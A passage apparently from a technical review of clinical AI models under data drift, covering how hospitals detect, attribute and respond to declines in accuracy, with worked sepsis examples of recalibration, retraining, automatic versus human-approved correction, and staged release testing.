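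In practice, the hospital can't observe the same winter without the fault. Zhang and colleagues estimate such unobserved cases by importance weighting, which counts an old record more heavily if records like it have become more common. This can't work for anything absent from the old records, such as a new disease. Their tests on artificial and real data support the method, but in 2026 Rotalinti and colleagues still considered dividing a loss in performance among different kinds of drift an open problem. In their example, a sepsis model's alerts lead doctors to treat patients earlier. The alerts simultaneously change the patients' measurements, the tests that doctors order and the relation between inputs and labels. The Shapley formula can divide the loss only if the analyst can first separate these changes.

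A hospital can often act without knowing exactly how much of a model's accuracy loss each cause explains. *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, the paper that traced a readmission model's trouble to the extraction of one input, tests which groups of patients the model has become less accurate for and which variables could explain the loss. Users can set the tests to ignore losses too small to matter. If the tests point to kidney patients and creatinine, an engineer knows where to look.

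*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run AI models, describes Causal System Maps, a method by Leest and colleagues. The method maps how the outside world, the model and its supporting software affect one another, and uses Shapley values to trace an anomaly back along these links. This could distinguish a parsing error from seasonal variation and so prevent needless retraining. But somebody has to draw the map and revise it after each upgrade, and in most hospitals no single organisation knows the whole system.

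A project at the University of Southern California (USC) aims to automate both finding the cause of a failure and choosing a repair. Tang (2026) reports in *Making Medical AI More Reliable* that the three-year project began in August 2026 with nearly $900,000 from the US National Science Foundation. Its leader, Ruishan Liu, plans software that identifies which data caused a failure, uses language models to help propose reasons, and recommends the most cost-effective repair. A separate log would record the history of every data sample, including scanner settings and processing steps. An agent would connect these parts, and medical experts would approve high-stakes repairs. The project has not published results. Its first tests will be in radiation oncology, where data are scarce and researchers cannot simply discard faulty records.

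The plan does not specify how software would identify high-stakes repairs. Even adding a laboratory code, which looks routine, can do harm if nobody converts the units.

### Choosing between responses

A hospital can continue to use the model, repair its data feed, let software adapt the model, suspend the model, or escalate the decision to a named person. It can combine these responses, for example by suspending the model while an engineer repairs the feed. During any suspension, clinicians need a fallback, such as an older score or ordinary practice.

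Rotalinti and colleagues base the choice of response on four features of the drift: velocity, magnitude, cause and impact. Velocity covers both speed and direction. They suggest that a gradual drift might take five to ten years, and an abrupt one might take days or weeks. A fall in sensitivity leads to more missed diagnoses, while a fall in specificity leads to more unnecessary tests and treatment. Even an apparent improvement deserves attention, because in a sepsis model, for example, it might only mean that alerts have started to influence the labels.

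The magnitude of a change has no universal unit and might be measured as a loss of AUROC, a calibration error or the number of patients whose treatment would change. The number of patients is the most useful measure to a hospital, because the hospital can compare it with its fallback. Rotalinti and colleagues propose that the hospital set a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance, then revise them as it learns more about the consequences. They would allow more false positives in a screening program than false negatives in an emergency triage tool.

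Impact includes harm to patients, extra work, legal duties and unequal effects on different groups. A loss of performance that is small on average may still be unacceptable if it falls entirely on one ethnic group. A change can also have an impact even if the model is still correct. If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, more of them will exceed the alert threshold, and nurses will need time to respond to the extra alerts.

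The framework would sort some of the invented hospital's problems as follows:

| Problem | Speed | Cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the creatinine results disappear | Overnight | Known after a day | Repair the feed; suspend the model if the fallback is safer |
| The sepsis rate doubles in winter | Weeks | Confirmed by reading charts | Adjust all risks, then reverse the change in spring |
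| Better treatment slowly lowers risk | Years | Suspected | Continue, track calibration and plan an update |
| Scores suddenly double | Overnight | Unknown | Suspend and escalate |

The choice also depends on whether outcome labels are available and whether staff can reverse the change. Without these labels, the hospital can't check whether an adaptation worked. Staff can restore an old code list in minutes, but they can't undo the treatment patients received while the wrong list was in use.

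Guidance differs on whether the hospital must know the cause before it updates a model. Rotalinti and colleagues expect a sudden, large drift after a new policy or guideline to trigger an update "regardless of root cause". *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that developers find the precise cause before choosing a remedy such as retraining or recalibration. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise describes retraining as an option after an investigation rather than an automatic response to every shift.

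The creatinine fault supports the stricter rule. A model retrained on the faulty data would learn that patients without a result have a risk of 3.7%. When engineers later repaired the feed, they would cause a second data shift. The true figure would return to 2%, and the model would predict almost twice that. Patients need not be exposed to a faulty model while the cause is investigated, because *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends thresholds at which a department temporarily stops using the model.

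### The cost of waiting

Suppose that a fault causes the invented model to miss 2 extra sepsis cases a week. A human review takes three weeks, so waiting for it costs 6 missed cases. Software could repair the fault immediately, but there is a 10% chance that the repair is wrong. A wrong repair causes 5 extra missed cases a week until somebody notices. If that takes T weeks, the expected cost of automatic repair is

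0.10 × 5 × T = 0.5 × T

This is 2 missed cases if staff notice after 4 weeks and 10 if they notice after 20. The two options are equal when 0.5 × T = 6, or T = 12 weeks.

The table also includes two variations. In one, 30% of automatic repairs are wrong. In the other, the hospital suspends the model during the three-week review, and the fallback misses 1 more case a week than the model did before the fault.

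| Choice | Noticed after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the review | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Repair automatically, 10% wrong | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Repair automatically, 30% wrong | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Suspend and use the fallback | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suspending the model is better than waiting here because the fallback performs better than the damaged model. If the fallback missed 3 extra cases a week, suspending the model would lead to 9 extra missed cases, and the hospital would do better to keep using it despite the fault. A hospital therefore needs to know in advance how well its fallback performs.

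The calculation slightly favours automatic repair because it ignores what happens after staff discover a mistake. If they then undo the repair and spend three weeks on a review, the original fault returns and each wrong repair leads to another 6 missed cases. That adds 0.6 to the expected number of missed cases under automatic repair and lowers the break-even point to just under 11 weeks.

Two options with the same average outcome can also carry different risks. At 12 weeks, waiting and automatic repair both lead to an expected 6 missed cases. But waiting always leads to about 6, while automatic repair has a 90% chance of leading to none and a 10% chance of leading to 60. A hospital may reasonably prefer to wait because the number of missed cases is more predictable.

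How soon a hospital notices a wrong repair depends mostly on its monitoring. A wrong repair would raise the number of missed cases from 4 to 9 out of 20, and by the earlier sample size formula, detecting a change that large requires only about 23 septic patients. Collecting them takes little more than a week, and their labels take about another week to arrive. A hospital that measures sensitivity should therefore notice within a month and could often justify the automatic repair. A hospital without outcome labels might take much longer than 12 weeks to notice.

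Many hospitals may be in that position. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, announced in December that it would build a monitoring system for AI devices under an FDA contract. One of its vice-presidents said that hospitals lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools work as intended. ECRI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Mayo's failure to collect outcome labels for a model it otherwise monitored closely.

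The 10% error rate is the least supported number in the example because nobody has published an error rate for automatic repairs in hospitals. The method by Roschewitz and colleagues failed to identify 5% to 15% of changes in the disease rate, so 10% is plausible. But some of those failures were undetected shifts, which would not have triggered a repair.

### Referring one patient or reporting a fault

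Who should be alerted depends on whether a problem affects one patient or the whole system. If a model cannot give a reliable prediction for a patient, the nurse or doctor at the bedside has to know within minutes so that they can examine the patient. If the feed has lost a laboratory code, the alert has to reach an engineer who can correct the code list or someone who can suspend the model.

COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego, returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, for example because entries are missing or wrong. The clinician then assesses the patient without the model. This prevents a confident score based on unfamiliar data, but staff get no warning about a septic patient whose result is indeterminate, so they must not take "indeterminate" to mean low risk.

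Such results can also reveal a fault in the system. Suppose the invented model adopts the same output and normally returns it for 25 patients a week. If the number rises to 100 after a software upgrade, the hospital should alert the engineers as well as send the 75 extra patients to nurses for individual assessment. If the hospital relied on the nurses alone, each would see only a few odd cases and nobody would notice the pattern.

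Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model also works on single cases. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes how it checks an AI system that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other models of different designs examine the same scan. The radiologist can then have more, similar or less confidence in the main system's result, depending on the share of the five that agree with it, from 0% to 100%. The method needs only the main system's answer, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose maker keeps the model secret.

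In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about uncertain results were worthwhile whenever the main system had reported a bleed. When it had reported no bleed, the value of a warning depended on how common bleeds were, and false alarms often outweighed the gains if bleeds were rare.

The share of the monitor's warnings that are right depends on how many bleeds the main system misses. Suppose the main system finds no bleed on 1,000 scans, and the monitor flags half of its mistakes and 5% of its correct answers. If 100 of the scans do contain a bleed, the monitor flags 50 of them and 45 clear scans, so more than half of its warnings are right. If only 10 contain a bleed, it flags 5 of them and about 50 clear scans, so a radiologist has to recheck about 11 scans to find one mistake.

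Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is correct. The monitor's mistakes usually involved scans that are difficult for radiologists too, such as those with very small bleeds. A new scanner could cause all six models to make the same error, and the radiologist would see 100% agreement on a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues recommend the monitor for identifying a decline in performance, but their reported results concern confidence in individual scans. The monitor also performed unequally across sex, age and racial groups. Each new use requires labelled data to train the five models.

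### The people who receive the alarms

Every referral needs someone with time to deal with it. At Mayo, a routine check of one model took 10 to 20 minutes a week. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need 8 to 17 hours a week for checks, not counting time spent investigating alarms. Faults at Mayo took up to a week to repair when IT staff were on furlough, so a policy of escalating everything can fail for lack of staff.

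Alarm fatigue makes this worse, because staff who receive many false or unclear alarms respond more slowly and may ignore a real one. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* lists poorly explained alerts as one cause. "The model has not received half of today's creatinine results; use the older sepsis score" tells a nurse what to do, unlike "Creatinine distribution changed, p = 0.0001." A hospital can also send the clearer alert once to each ward instead of once for every patient.

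The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Fang and colleagues name it as a possible cause of misdiagnosis with radiology AI. They also cite evidence that doctors are more likely to use a prediction that comes with a clear statement of confidence. Their monitor is meant to provide that statement, but this becomes dangerous when the stated confidence is wrong.

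Automation bias can also affect the people who approve repairs. If nine out of ten proposals are good, a busy reviewer may start approving all of them. Suppose the three-week review at the invented hospital catches only half of the wrong repairs. Six cases are still missed during the wait, and the wrong repairs that get through, 5% of all proposals, add an average of 0.25 missed cases for every week they go unnoticed. Automatic repair is then better unless a mistake would go unnoticed for more than 24 weeks, twice the earlier threshold. Human approval is worth the delay only if reviewers have the time and test results to recognise a bad repair and permission to refuse it.

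### Correction with and without human approval

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, wants to reduce the need for such reviews. Its *PRECISE-AI* describes a program to develop tools that detect a loss of accuracy in clinical AI, find its root cause and correct it "without the need for human oversight". One group of researchers would extract outcome labels from hospital data. Another would monitor models against those labels, diagnose any decline, and suggest or make corrections. Others would study how to communicate uncertainty, share data between institutions and test the results independently.

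According to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*, software may update a marketed clinical model only if the FDA has cleared a predetermined change control plan for it and the plan's conditions are met. Clinicians still make the final decisions about patients. In its launch announcement, ARPA-H promised ways to notify clinicians, developers, hospital administrators and regulators when a model's performance declines. People would therefore approve the rules for corrections in advance and hear about problems, but they would not have to approve each correction.

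ARPA-H told applicants to assume a start in July 2025. Each team working on labels or corrections would begin with two clinical uses and later add two more. Each label team would also start with three clinical sites. The program page marks the call for proposals as closed but lists no funded teams or results, though ARPA-H may have made awards without listing them there. ARPA-H has selected teams for ADVOCATE, but that is a separate program to build an AI system for patients with heart disease.

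Without results, the case for PRECISE-AI rests on arguments, some of them good. Patients with sepsis can't wait three weeks for a committee to approve a correction. According to the program page, hospitals now rely mainly on doctors to notice when a model declines, and they may notice only after a misdiagnosis. Software can check every model every night, apply the same rule each time and record what it did. Leaving a model unchanged also carries risks. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, tells users to expect the performance of locked models to decline. If people have already tested a type of correction, requiring another approval before each use may delay it without providing new information.

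One argument for having a person approve every change is that the software may lack the information needed to identify the cause. An engineer can learn from a phone call that the laboratory changed its system on Monday, while a program with access only to the model's data may attribute the shift to a change in the patients. The outcome labels may also be wrong, as when a new note template made sepsis seem more common than it was. An automatic system that relied on those labels would raise every patient's predicted risk, and the correction would look successful because the system would use the same labels to evaluate it. If many hospitals used the same software, they could all make this mistake in the same week.

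Waiting may also do less harm than advocates of automatic correction suggest. Three weeks of review make little difference when a model loses calibration slowly, and several of the clinical models described earlier remained accurate for years. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and others that found some decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but it warns against applying that figure to pathology tools and calls decline a risk rather than a certainty.

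Automatic correction is most defensible when the cause is known, staff can reverse the change, and a test can show within hours whether it worked. Restoring a lost laboratory code meets these conditions if software converts the units and compares the results with the chart. Retraining a sepsis model usually does not, because the labels arrive late and the model's own alerts have influenced them. A person should approve that retraining and have enough evidence to reject it.

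Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden separate the decisions in a similar way. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, describes their framework AEGIS, which they published in October 2026. The framework's rules lead to approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection for each new version of a model. A separate alarm monitors the version already in use, so a hospital can learn of problems with its current model even when no replacement is ready.

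Software could also suspend a model automatically, which is safer than letting the software change the model. If the software at the hypothetical hospital switches the model off by mistake, clinicians notice the missing scores the same day, and the fallback misses about one extra case a week until somebody switches the model back on. A wrong correction is harder to notice because the scores keep arriving and look normal.

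## Ways to adapt a model

Adapting a model can range from adding one line to a code list to fitting a new model from scratch. Larger changes can correct more kinds of data shift, but they need more outcome labels and are harder to check. The wrong change can also hide a fault that an engineer could have fixed quickly.

### Correcting a code mapping

The smallest change repairs the inputs and leaves the model's formula alone. For the lost creatinine results, an engineer would take these steps:

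1. List the codes in the feed that the mapping lacks, and find 14682-9.
2. Confirm with the laboratory that it stands for the same test.
3. Add the code, and divide its values by 88.4 to turn micromoles per litre into milligrams per decilitre.
4. Replay recent messages and compare the model's inputs with the patients' charts.

This requires a few dozen messages and no outcome labels. It works when the same information arrives in another form, but fails when the new test is not interchangeable with the old one. For example, high-sensitivity troponin tests detect smaller amounts than older tests, so their results could change the meaning of the old input. However, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) found no data shift after two Toronto hospitals switched to such a test in 2015.

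### Shifting the intercept

The next smallest change adds one number, a, to every patient's log odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(p_new) = logit(p) + a

Adding a constant a to everyone's log odds multiplies their odds by eᵃ. In the university lecture *Updating risk prediction models*, Feng estimates a by fitting a logistic regression to recent outcomes, with the coefficient of the old log odds fixed at 1 so that only the intercept, a, can change.

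Shifting the intercept suits label shift. When a bad winter doubles the sepsis rate, every patient's odds of sepsis rise by a factor of 2.09, so a is ln 2.09, or 0.74. Because a is a single number, estimating it takes few outcomes. The invented hospital could estimate it to within about 0.45 after one week of labels and 0.22 after four. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the study of COVID-19 patients in New York, changing the intercept alone worked almost as well as changing both the intercept and the slope.

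The shift cannot change the order of patients, so it can neither harm the ranking nor repair it.

### How recalibration hides the creatinine fault

Suppose a simple version of the invented model gives a 12% risk to the 100 patients a week with high creatinine and 2% to the other 400. It predicts 12 + 8 = 20 cases of sepsis, and 20 occur. The new laboratory system then sends 200 of the week's 400 creatinine results with the unread code. This time the lost results include a disproportionate share of the high ones, 75 of 100, perhaps because the wards with the sickest patients use the new code most.

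The model now predicts 25 × 0.12 + 475 × 0.02 = 12.5 cases, an average risk of 2.5%, while 4% of patients still develop sepsis. An analyst who sees only these two averages would calculate

a = logit(0.04) − logit(0.025) = −3.178 + 3.664 ≈ 0.49

Everyone's odds rise by a factor of 1.63, and the predicted total returns to 19.9. The table compares this with correcting the mapping:

| Patients each week | True risk | Predicted after the fault | After the intercept shift | After the mapping correction |
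|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 with a high result that arrives | 12% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 75 with a high result that is lost | 12% | 2% | 3.2% | 12% |
| 400 others | 2% | 2% | 3.2% | 2% |
| Average | 4% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4% |

The shift restores the average but makes 425 correct predictions wrong. The 75 patients with missing results are still ranked the same as the low-risk patients. At an alert threshold of 10%, the model flags 25 patients, including 3 of the 20 with sepsis, the same as before the shift. With all its inputs, it would flag 12 of the 20. The AUROC also stays at 0.55, down from 0.71 before the fault.

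A monitor that compares predicted with observed cases would now show 20 and 20, and its alarm would stop. If an engineer later corrected the mapping and left the intercept shift in place, the model would predict 31 cases a week.

### Refitting the intercept and slope

Logistic recalibration also multiplies the old log odds by a slope, b:

logit(p_new) = a + b · logit(p)

A slope below 1 pulls predictions towards the middle, which helps when they were too extreme from the start or when the model's inputs have become less informative. Estimating the slope requires outcomes from patients with both high and low scores.

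This conceals even more when applied to the creatinine fault. The best fit is a = −0.63 and b = 0.69, which leaves the 25 patients at 12% and raises the other 475 to 3.6%. Those 475 develop sepsis at that rate (17 cases), so the calibration curve is perfect. But nine of the 17 are patients with lost results, who should have a risk of 12%. The only remaining clue is the slope. If it falls to 0.69 within a few weeks, somebody should inspect the feed before accepting the correction.

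Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any calibration curve that never falls. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it on loan data as an alternative to retraining that needs fewer resources. Isotonic regression can give two patients the same risk but never reverses their order, so it could not repair the ranking either.

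Feng's next step, model revision, can change the order because it adds corrections for particular inputs:

logit(p_new) = a + b · logit(p) + Σ cₛxₛ

Each cₛ adjusts the weight of one input, xₛ. The formula needs only the old model's output and the inputs, so a hospital can use it with a commercial model whose workings are secret. But each extra coefficient increases the risk of fitting noise. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied three updates to a model of complications after lung surgery. The first lowered the intercept by 0.65, which roughly halved every patient's predicted odds. The second also multiplied the coefficients by about 1.34. The third re-estimated each coefficient separately, which changed the estimated effect of open chest surgery from a 64% increase in the odds to a 60% decrease. The AUROC rose only from 0.694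 to 0.703. Such a large reversal with so little improvement is more likely to come from a small sample than from a change in surgery.

### Reweighting old records

After covariate shift, an analyst can refit the model to old records while giving more weight to those that resemble today's patients:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

A classifier trained to tell old records from new ones can supply these weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a record with a predicted probability c of being new gets a weight of c / (1 − c). The method doesn't need outcome labels for the new patients, so the analyst can start without waiting for them.

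Suppose patients over 85 made up 5% of the training data and make up 15% of admissions after a new ward opens. Reweighting then counts each of their training records three times and every other record 0.89 times. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², from 10,000 records to about 8,300. If patients over 85 had made up only 0.5% of the training data, each of their 50 records would count 30 times, and the effective sample size would fall to about 1,900. Reweighting cannot give any weight to a kind of patient who never appeared in the training data.

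Reweighting also assumes that the risk for given inputs has not changed. After the creatinine fault, reweighting would give extra weight to earlier patients without a creatinine result, so the refitted model would rely even more on the false link between a missing result and low risk.

For label shift, the weights depend on the outcome. If sepsis rises from 4% to 8%, each old septic record counts 0.08 / 0.04 = 2 times and each other record 0.92 / 0.96 = 0.96 times. Shifting the intercept by 0.74 has the same effect with less work. If labels are late, the analyst can estimate the new rate from the alerts:

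new rate = (alert rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

This is the calculation behind the earlier winter example, and a virus that causes false alerts would mislead it in the same way.

### Retraining

Retraining chooses new values for all the model's coefficients, θ, by minimising the total error over a recent period:

minimise Σ loss(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ))

Refitting the whole model suits concept shift because it can learn a new relation between every input and the outcome, but it also needs the most data. A common rule of thumb is to have ten cases of the outcome per coefficient, so a model with 50 inputs would need 500 septic patients, or 25 weeks of admissions. If the shift happened ten weeks ago, 15 of those weeks would reflect the old relation.

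Some updates lie between recalibration and full retraining. Feng suggests keeping the branches of a decision tree and recalculating only the risk at the end of each branch, or retraining only the last layer of a neural network. Whatever the retraining method, the model also learns from faults in the records, including outcomes that its own alerts have altered.

A retrained model can have a better AUROC and still rank some patients worse. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) therefore describes choosing among candidate updates by a combined score:

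β · AUROC + (1 − β) · C

C measures how well the update preserves the old model's correct rankings. The invented model ranks 7,680 of 9,600 pairs correctly. Suppose one candidate ranks 7,872 correctly but reverses 400 that the old model had right, while another ranks 7,776 correctly and reverses only 100. Their AUROCs are 0.82 and 0.81, and if C is the share of correct pairs preserved, their C values are 0.95 and 0.99. With β = 0.5, the second candidate scores higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.88. Preferring it seems sensible when clinicians already know how the old model behaves, though the choice of β is arbitrary.

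### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing how extensively to update a model. As Feng explains it, an analyst tries every update from an intercept shift to a new model, then compares each simpler update's error with the new model's. The test selects the simplest update that is not significantly worse. If the p-value is 0.001 for an intercept shift and 0.06 for updating both intercept and slope, the analyst updates both.

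In simulations, the test usually recommended what theory would suggest:

| Change in the data | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Different mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| Different outcome rate | Intercept correction |
| Different relation between inputs and outcome | Refitting |

Calibration after the recommended updates was similar to or better than calibration after more complex ones. With small samples of real VA hospital admissions, however, the test chose updates that later performance showed were too simple. The test relies on finding significant differences between updates, and it finds almost none when there are few patients.

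A larger problem is that the test compares updates fitted to the same data, so it cannot detect a fault in those data. If half the creatinine results are missing, they are missing for every candidate. In the worked example, a new model with the same inputs could do no better than recalibrating the intercept and slope, so the test would approve the recalibration, which hides the fault.

Most other evidence also favours small updates. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every strategy did better than leaving the model alone, but refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2026 paper, summarises a later study in which Davis's team monitored a model of kidney injury after heart catheterization. Over six years,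 guided by the same test, the team retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, which left it better calibrated than both the original and a version retrained every year.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, which concerns early pregnancies, used a different test that led to larger updates. The test selected refitting in both datasets, although the Brier scores were only slightly better than with recalibration (0.157 versus 0.158 in one dataset and 0.266 versus 0.267 in the other). With enough data, a significance test will select a more complicated update even when the gain is too small for clinicians to notice.

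Updating can also make a model worse when nothing has changed. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models had worse calibration than the model that was not updated. Each update had fitted the model to chance variation, a problem Feng calls over-updating.

### Continual learning

Continual learning repeats the updates as data arrive, usually starting from the current model's coefficients. Subasri and colleagues tested it on the records of 143,049 patients from general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19.

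Each simulated day, software used an MMD test to compare the model's outputs for the latest 14 days with those from the training period. A significant difference triggered an update. Only the update required outcome labels. The best settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01, a test on 1,000 hospital stays, and updates every 120 days with data from the previous 60. Training on all patients worked better than training only on those whose outcome the model had predicted correctly.

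Updates triggered by drift did better than updates at fixed intervals, and better than a locked model during the pandemic, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the locked model, which would take a model from near guessing to near perfection. Their original model already had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.87 for most groups of diagnoses. If the figure is in percentage points, the gain is only 0.0044, which would make little noticeable difference in a hospital. The team also seems to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data on which it measured the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. The study shows that the method can run on hospital data, but it is weak evidence that patients would gain much.

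### Adapting without outcome labels

Some methods adapt a model's predictions as soon as new patients arrive, before anybody knows their outcomes. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, do this for new scanners and image software. Several of them worked for Kheiron, a company that makes AI for breast screening. Their method changes scores in three steps:

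1. Calculate F_ref, the share of reference images that score at or below each value, and F_new, the same for images from the new scanner.
2. Match the two, so that a score s becomes the reference score with the same rank: s_new = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)).
3. Apply this conversion to every later image from that scanner.

If the top 10% of scores began at 0.5 on the old scanner and begin at 0.7 on the new one, a score of 0.7 on the new scanner is converted to 0.5, so the old alert threshold works again.

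The team tested a mammography model on three makes of scanner that were not in its training data. On one of them, the conversion raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two, the index barely changed, at about 0.60 and 0.64, but the conversion restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Scans from about 250 women on the new scanner were enough, and a busy screening service can collect these in days. When the team simulated a software update that sharpened the images, the method adapted quickly using the previous two weeks of scans.

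The conversion keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot reverse a drop in AUROC. It also assumes that the disease is about as common as before. If the invented hospital used it in the winter when sepsis doubled, the method would correct the rise from 80 alerts to 93 as if it were a fault, removing 13 alerts. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic use when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days between detection and correction so that a person can look for other causes. That delay matters little in screening, but it is long for intensive care.

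More ambitious methods are meant to make the model insensitive to changes in the data. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compared several on intensive care records from Boston. Domain generalization searches for patterns that hold in every past period. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses unlabelled records from the new period. In one version, a second neural network is trained to predict which period a patient comes from, and the main network is trained to represent patients in a way that makes those predictions fail.

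For sepsis in 2017–2019, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%, the results per 100 patients (11 with sepsis) were:

| Training data | Septic patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019 with the second network | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Ordinary training on newer records helped, while the special method prevented one false alarm. Across all the tasks, some of these methods did slightly better than ordinary training and others slightly worse. One likely reason is that they force the model to describe earlier and newer patients in similar ways. If sepsis has become rarer, that can make the descriptions of healthy newer patients more like those of earlier patients with sepsis.

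*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, a later paper from the same group, reports that models that first learned general patterns from large numbers of unlabelled records were more robust to change over time. This approach has to begin before deployment, so it cannot fix a model already in use.

### Forgetting and small groups

Updating a model only on recent patients can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned earlier and becomes less accurate for kinds of patients missing from the new data. For example, a sepsis model updated on summer admissions may become less accurate for influenza patients, a problem that would appear only in winter. Guan and colleagues point out that forgetting affects future patients who resemble the old cases. In Toronto, longer training at each update caused forgetting and overfitting.

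Their review lists three remedies. Rehearsal mixes stored old records into each update. Freezing leaves some of the model's layers unchanged. Regularization penalises large changes from the old coefficients:

minimise (error on new patients) + λ · ‖θ − θ_old‖²

A large λ preserves what the model has already learned but prevents it from adapting. Rehearsal has a similar drawback, because after a treatment has changed the risk, the model learns an outdated risk from the old records.

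Small groups are at particular risk because each update uses little data from them. In 60 days, the invented hospital admits about 4,300 patients, 171 of them septic. A group that makes up 1% of admissions contributes 43 patients and perhaps two sepsis cases, so the update's effect on that group could depend on chance. Frequent updates repeat this risk, and small losses in performance can add up even if each update passes its test.

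Recalibration can also give a small group inaccurate predictions. In the earlier example, where sepsis doubles only among kidney patients, an intercept shift would raise everyone's predicted risk from 4% to 4.4%. That is slightly too high for most patients and little more than half the kidney patients' true risk of 8%. Adding inputs does not always help. When Subasri and colleagues added diagnosis codes to their model, its overall accuracy improved but the gaps between groups of diagnoses widened.

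### Hospitals that adapt separately

If each hospital adapts its own copy of a model, the copies can give the same patient different scores. For example, after each hospital corrects its copy's intercept, a patient who scores 20% at a hospital where 4% of patients develop sepsis would score 34% at one where 8% do. Both scores can be right. But if the second hospital records more sepsis only because its doctors order more blood cultures, the difference comes from testing practice, and a patient transferred from the first hospital to the second would appear to become sicker without any change in condition.

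The Toronto study found both benefits and drawbacks to local adaptation. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at those hospitals, by 0.05. Further adjustment to community hospitals improved results at every site except one, which did best with a model that left out one particular other hospital. But the more community data the team used to adjust a shared model, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. If a maker updates one model for all its customers, data from the hospitals that send the most could make it worse for the rest.

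Local copies also make faults harder to trace. When 40 hospitals run the same model, a problem at one is a warning to the other 39, but after a year of separate retraining it may have little relevance to them. A compromise is to share the model and let each hospital change only the intercept. The maker can then compare the 40 intercepts and contact any hospital whose intercept suddenly changes, for example by 0.49.

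## Testing an update before and after release

An update that fits recent records well may still do worse on future patients. A hospital can limit the harm by testing each update in stages, first on past records, then on live data without showing clinicians the scores, and then on a few wards. A long series of updates can still slowly make a model worse, even if each one passed its test.

### A release procedure

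Suppose developers have refitted the invented hospital's sepsis model, which now reads both creatinine codes. They could release the new version in seven steps:

1. Before the refitting starts, a data manager sets aside recent admissions with checked outcome labels. The developers cannot see these test data.
2. Clinicians and developers write down the acceptance criteria. For example, the AUROC must be no more than 0.01 below the current version's, the predicted number of sepsis cases must be within 10% of the true number, and there must be no more than 90 alerts a week.
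3. Software tests the new version once on the reserved data, for all patients and for each subgroup named in the criteria.
4. The new version runs in shadow mode for several weeks while clinicians still see the current version's scores.
5. Two wards start using the new version, and the others keep the current one.
6. If the results meet the criteria, the whole hospital switches, and staff monitor the inputs, scores and outcomes.
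7. If a measure crosses a limit set in advance, the hospital restores the previous version, which it has stored with its code list, unit conversions and alert threshold.

Software can run the tests, compare the results with the criteria, collect the shadow scores and restore the old version on its own. But people have to check the labels and decide how many missed cases would be acceptable in return for fewer false alarms. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a project, VIOLA-AI, that divides the work this way. Radiologists label new scans and correct the model's outlines, and software retrains the model on these cases almost immediately. The guide discourages retraining without such supervision in healthcare.

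The subgroup check in step 3 is too weak if it blocks an update only when the harm is statistically significant. Suppose the test data include 20 kidney patients with sepsis. The current version misses 4 of them, and the new one misses the same 4 and 2 more. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.5), so the update would pass. But the same data are compatible with a loss of about 20 percentage points in sensitivity. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test instead, which releases an update only if the data rule out a loss larger than a set tolerance. If the evidence is insufficient for any predefined group, the current model stays in use.

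The stricter rule can also delay good updates. If two equally good versions disagree on 10% of septic patients, the hospital needs about 62 septic kidney patients for an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point loss. At two such patients a week, that takes 31 weeks.

### Using the same test data again

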